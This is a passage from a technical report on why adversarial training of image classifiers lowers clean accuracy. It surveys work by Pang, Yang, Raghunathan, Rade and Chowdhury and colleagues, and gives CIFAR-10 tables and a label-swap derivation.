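| Cityscapes, ordinary training | Clean | 58.29 | 33.84 | 37.95 |
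| | PGD | 1.31 | 14.49 | 30.76 |
| | BPDA | 1.31 | 6.82 | 11.64 |

For the adversarially trained networks, the gains of about three to four points under BPDA appear real, though a better attack might reduce them. For the ordinary network, BPDA removes about two thirds of the apparent gain, and the repair lowers the score on clean images by 20 points. The repair is also slow, taking about 1.65 seconds per image instead of 0.016 on another segmentation task. Mao and colleagues suggest first detecting which images are under attack and repairing only those.

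The choice of transformation matters because the network must already be equivariant to it. When Mao and colleagues used one transformation at a time on Cityscapes, resizing gave a score of 26.00, flips 20.50 and 15-degree rotations 17.03. Rotations of 90 degrees gave only 8.61, less than the 9.60 from enforcing invariance. They explain that segmentation networks are not equivariant to such large rotations even on clean images.

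## Whether the definition causes the loss of accuracy

Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by about eight points compared with ordinary training of the same architecture. Pang and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the standard robust error. They argue that an over-smoothed model, rather than the true label distribution, minimises this error, and that an over-smoothed model makes more mistakes.

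The earlier examples support everything except the claim that training for invariance causes mistakes. In the two-input example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and on the logistic curve, training for invariance flattened the probabilities but left every hard label correct. The accuracy gains from squared error do not support that claim either, because that method also trains for invariance.

### From flat probabilities to wrong labels

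Pang and colleagues do not derive the step from smoothness to mistakes, so the derivation below is original to this report. It assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a hard label that never changes within any B(x).

Suppose the true hard label at a point x' is c, but the model's most probable label there is k. Now swap the model's probabilities for c and k at x'. Every original image x that an attacker can turn into x' also has the hard label c, so its true probability of c is at least as high as its true probability of k. The swap changes the KL divergence between the true distribution at x and the prediction at x' by

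$$-\left(p_d(c|x)-p_d(k|x)\right)\log\frac{p_\theta(k|x')}{p_\theta(c|x')}$$

The swap never raises the loss. For example, if the true probabilities at x are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and the model gives them 0.3 and 0.6 at x', swapping the model's two probabilities lowers the loss by 0.5 × log 2 ≈ 0.35.

Since the loss at x' does not rise for any original image, the worst loss over B(x) does not rise either. Making the swap wherever the top label is wrong therefore turns any minimiser of the standard robust error into a minimiser that gives the right hard label everywhere. This model is as accurate as the true label distribution, both on clean images and under attack, so flattening alone does not reduce accuracy.

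The same argument works for squared error. If there are only two labels, it also works for the original formula of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the label. With three or more labels, the swap can raise the loss against that attacker, so the argument would need another step.

Pang and colleagues themselves assume constant hard labels to justify measuring robust accuracy in the usual way. Under that assumption, their explanation of the lost accuracy has to rely on limited data or limited models. One plausible mechanism is that invariance flattens predictions toward 0.5, so a smaller training error can change the hard label. On the logistic curve with a budget of 1, the true probability at x = 1 is 0.731, while the best prediction under invariance is 0.638. A training error that lowers either prediction by 0.2 changes the hard label only in the flattened model. But a flatter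 function may also be easier to learn, so the net effect could be to raise or lower accuracy.

### When the hard label changes

The result is different if the hard label can change. Take two equally likely inputs, a and b, that are in each other's perturbation sets and whose true probabilities of being "cat" are 0.9 and 0.4. By the same calculation as before, the standard robust error is lowest when the model returns the average, 0.65, at both inputs.

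Under the true distribution, the most likely label is "cat" at a and "dog" at b, and predicting these labels is right (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 75% of the time. The constant model predicts "cat" at both and is right (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 65% of the time. Here the definition does cause a loss of accuracy, and SCORE would avoid it.

However, the constant model also scores higher on the usual test of robustness, with a robust accuracy of 65% compared with 0% for the accurate model. The accurate model gives different answers at a and b, so an attacker who knows the label can always choose the point where the model's answer is wrong. Replacing the training loss with SCORE would not reconcile clean and robust accuracy in this case unless the test changed too.

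Clean accuracy suffers in this way only if b occurs naturally. If b arises only through attacks, a flexible enough model can give any answer for b without affecting its accuracy on clean images. In the human studies, attacks changed the label of several percent of CIFAR-10 images, but that doesn't mean clean accuracy must fall by a similar amount.

### How far apart the classes are

The label swap works even if the hard label is not constant, as long as any two natural images that an attacker can turn into the same x' have the same hard label. This holds whenever images with different hard labels are more than 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between such images in the $\ell_\infty$ norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

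| Dataset | Distance between the closest training images with different labels | Budget ε | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Among the remaining images, every distance is more than twice the budget, and test images are even further from the nearest training images with other labels.

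They then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any distribution whose classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at least 2r from every class but its own. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer does not change. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these datasets.

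The proof applies to the whole distribution, but the measurements cover only the images collected so far, and adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect close pairs to be rare. The proof also assumes that each image has one certain label, and the 60/40 cat doesn't have one.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy exists in a simple setting. Yang and colleagues describe this setting as similar to the artificial task of Kamath and colleagues, in which one feature usually matches the label, +1 or −1, and many others are only weakly related to it.

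Suppose the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 100 weak features, each with standard deviation 1 and an average of 0.2 times the label. Adding up the weak features gives the right answer about 98% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.4 can shift every average to −0.2 times the label, and the sum is then right only about 2% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. It is more robust but about 3 percentage points less accurate when there is no attack, and this trade-off remains however much data is available.

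In a sample of 50,000 from this task, the two closest examples with different labels would be roughly 2 apart, five times the budget. The sample would therefore pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is certain. Yang and colleagues object that the theorem requires a budget large enough to reverse the weak features, and that real budgets are much smaller than the distance between classes. But the distance between whole images is weak evidence of how strongly each weak feature depends on the label.

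As in Kamath and colleagues' task, reversing the weak features usually changes the true hard label too, so the changed answer would be correct under SCORE.

### Where the accuracy goes

If classifiers that are both robust and accurate exist, training must be failing to find them. Yang and colleagues report accuracy on both training and test images, which helps to show why. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy were lost with robust training compared with ordinary training of the same network.

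| Dataset | Method | Loss on training images | Loss on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 0.16 | 10.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 1.07 | 9.35 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial training | 1.50 | 3.14 |
| Restricted ImageNet | TRADES, β = 6 | 4.38 | 4.55 |
| MNIST, smaller network | TRADES, β = 6 | 2.50 | 1.66 |
| MNIST, larger network | TRADES, β = 6 | 0.39 | −0.08 |

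On CIFAR-10, robust networks classify nearly all the clean training images correctly but lose accuracy on new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that current robust training generalises poorly. If the definition forced mistakes even with unlimited data, it would normally cause them on training images too, although memorising the training set could hide the effect.

TRADES on Restricted ImageNet does not fit this explanation, because almost all of the accuracy loss also appears on training images. The smoothness penalty may be too strong there, or the network too small. The MNIST results suggest the network is too small, since the larger network loses almost no accuracy with the same penalty. Over-smoothing can therefore reduce accuracy when a network's capacity is limited, a case the label-swap argument excludes by assumption.

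To improve generalisation, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES at β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at β = 6, dropout raised accuracy under PGD by almost four points but clean accuracy by only 0.23 points. Clean accuracy was still about nine points lower than with ordinary training.

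### A trade-off without any change in the label

Limited data can produce a trade-off even when the two definitions of robustness agree. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) with a staircase-shaped function. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise. The attacker may shift an input by a fixed amount of less than one half, which never changes the correct output.

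With 40 examples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is nearly right at every whole number. Robust training must also make the curve flat around each example, which produces an irregular staircase that is often wrong at whole numbers missing from the sample. With 25,000 examples, the sample includes every whole number, and robust training has the lower error because it also learns the rare inputs in between. The loss function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a failure of optimisation cannot explain robust training's higher error with 40 examples.

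Raghunathan and colleagues also made the staircase flat, so that the robust solution was as simple as the ordinary one. Robust training then had lower error than ordinary training at every sample size. Adversarial training also reduced clean test error on MNIST, and did so most when there were few images. This contradicts the MNIST result of Tsipras and colleagues. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to a different initialisation.

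A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), explains how correct information can make a model worse. It studies linear regression where perturbed inputs have exactly the same output distribution as the originals. In a version of its example with three-number inputs, the true output is the sum of the first and third numbers, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner sees the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. Among the weights that fit, it picks those with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1).

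If the training data also include a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its correct value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the numbers are uncorrelated with averages of zero, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Examples that covered every direction would remove the error.

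The linear model is the strongest evidence against the view that the definition causes the loss of accuracy. SCORE would give the perturbed copy the same target, 1, so it would cause the same error. Such a trade-off can therefore arise even when the target matches the truth, but the linear model doesn't show how much of the loss in neural networks has this cause.

Raghunathan and colleagues tested a remedy called robust self-training. They trained an ordinary model, used it to label extra images, and then trained a robust model on all the images. They proved that in linear regression, the robust model's error on clean inputs is never higher than the ordinary model's. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 extra unlabeled images.

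| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images reduce the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training from 7.9 to 4.6 points, and the gap between ordinary training and TRADES from 11.2 to 6.7 points, even though both robust methods still train for invariance.

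In another experiment, training a model to be robust to rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, without any extra images. Training for invariance therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

### Margins wider than the budget

Robust training may also reduce accuracy by pushing the decision boundary further from the data than the perturbation budget requires. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed this explanation in 2022, along with a method called helper-based adversarial training (HAT). *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as TRADES with an additional penalty to prevent excessive margins.

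HAT creates a helper example by doubling the perturbation found by the attack. According to *HALO* (2025), it gives this example the label that an ordinary network assigns to the attacked image. If an attack on the robust network makes a cat look more like a dog, and the ordinary network classifies the attacked image as a dog, HAT trains the robust network to classify the image as a cat within the budget but as a dog at twice the distance. This keeps the boundary from moving too far out.

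*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a ResNet-18 trained with HAT at 84.90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.08% under AutoAttack. The TRADES network of Pang and colleagues, also a ResNet-18, reached 81.47% and 49.14%. The training settings may differ, but HAT's gain of more than three points in clean accuracy at nearly equal robustness is larger than the gain from squared error. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, also report that adding helper examples to several existing methods against robust overfitting raised clean accuracy without reducing robust accuracy.

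The standard robust error does not require a margin wider than the budget, so an excessive margin is a side effect of how networks learn. HAT's success suggests that part of the lost accuracy can be recovered while keeping invariance inside B(x). However, HAT's helper labels let the answer change with the image, an idea close to local equivariance but applied outside the perturbation set.

### A budget for each image

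A fixed budget may suit some images and be too large for others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* measures this with the margin rate Φ(r), the share of inputs that lie within distance r of the best ordinary classifier's boundary. It proves that with a budget of r, the best robust classifier's ordinary error exceeds the minimum by at most Φ(r). With unlimited data, robustness therefore lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point if only 1% of inputs lie that close to the boundary.

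A small increase in the perturbation budget can greatly increase the lowest achievable robust error. Suppose all cats are at 0 on a line and all dogs are at 1, with equal numbers of each. A boundary in the middle protects both groups if the budget is below 0.5. Just above 0.5, the two perturbation sets overlap, so no classifier can protect both groups. A classifier that always answers "cat" then ties for the lowest standard robust error, at 50%, although it is wrong about every dog.

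Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, therefore argue for a budget that adapts to each input. Their earlier paper requires a classifier to keep its answer constant only within the largest ball around x where the best ordinary classifier's answer is constant. The robustness requirement then adds no error for the best ordinary classifier. SCORE achieves the same for whole distributions by moving the target, while this definition keeps the target fixed and changes the size of B(x).

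Nobody knows the best ordinary classifier, so the paper estimates each budget from the distance to the nearest training example with a different label. Setting the budget to half that distance ensures that balls with different labels cannot overlap. But on CIFAR-10, where the smallest such distance is 0.212, this rule would give every training image a budget of at least 0.106, or 27/255. That is more than three times the standard budget, and about the size of change that reliably fooled people in earlier work. Pixel distance to the nearest training image with a different label is therefore a poor guide to where an image's label changes.

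The paper proves that training on such balls preserves the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier as the amount of data grows, provided that every label is certain. However, the number of examples in the proof grows faster than exponentially with the number of input values, so the result has no practical bearing on images with 3,072 input values.

### What happens as data grow

The explanations differ in what they predict for clean accuracy with unlimited data.

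| Explanation | Loss of clean accuracy with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Over-smoothing (Pang and colleagues) | Remains under the standard robust error, disappears under SCORE |
| Over-smoothing, corrected by the label-swap argument | Remains only where hard labels conflict or the model is too limited |
| Poor generalisation (Yang and colleagues) | Disappears |
| Too few examples (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Disappears, and can reverse |
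| Conflicting features (Tsipras and colleagues) | Remains |
| Excessive margins (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli) | No clear prediction |
| Unsuitable budgets (Chowdhury and Urner) | Remains with a fixed budget that is too large, disappears with an adaptive one |

Most of the evidence on CIFAR-10 suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from a shortage of data. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that it would close with enough images. Wang and colleagues later reached 93.25% clean accuracy with 50 million generated images, still using TRADES with β = 5. But these trends don't show that the gap would close completely. Measuring the remaining gap would require training an ordinary network of the same size on the same images.

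Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of limited data from the effect of changing labels, though only for linear classifiers and for errors under attack. They compare an unrestricted attacker with one who must leave the true score, and so the label distribution, unchanged. When labels are certain, the restricted attacker with a budget of ε does exactly as much damage as an unrestricted attacker with a budget of ρε. For $\ell_2$ attacks, ρ is the length of the part of the model's weight vector perpendicular to the true weight vector, divided by the length of the model's whole weight vector. As the amount of data grows, the model's weights line up with the true weights, so ρ approaches zero and the restricted attacker becomes harmless.

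An unrestricted attacker can change the correct answer. Suppose the true score is normally distributed with the decision boundary at its mean, the labels are certain, and the attacker can shift the score by 0.1 standard deviations. About 8% of inputs lie within that distance of the boundary, so even a perfect classifier has a standard robust error of about 8%. More data cannot lower this figure, because the attacker changes the correct answer on those inputs. Under SCORE, the same classifier would have zero error.

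A neural network's predicted probabilities could test for over-smoothing better than its accuracy does. If hard labels rarely conflict, more data should restore the accuracy of models trained for invariance but leave their probabilities too flat. Researchers could check this by training robust networks on larger and larger datasets and comparing their predicted probabilities on clean images with the label shares in CIFAR-10H.
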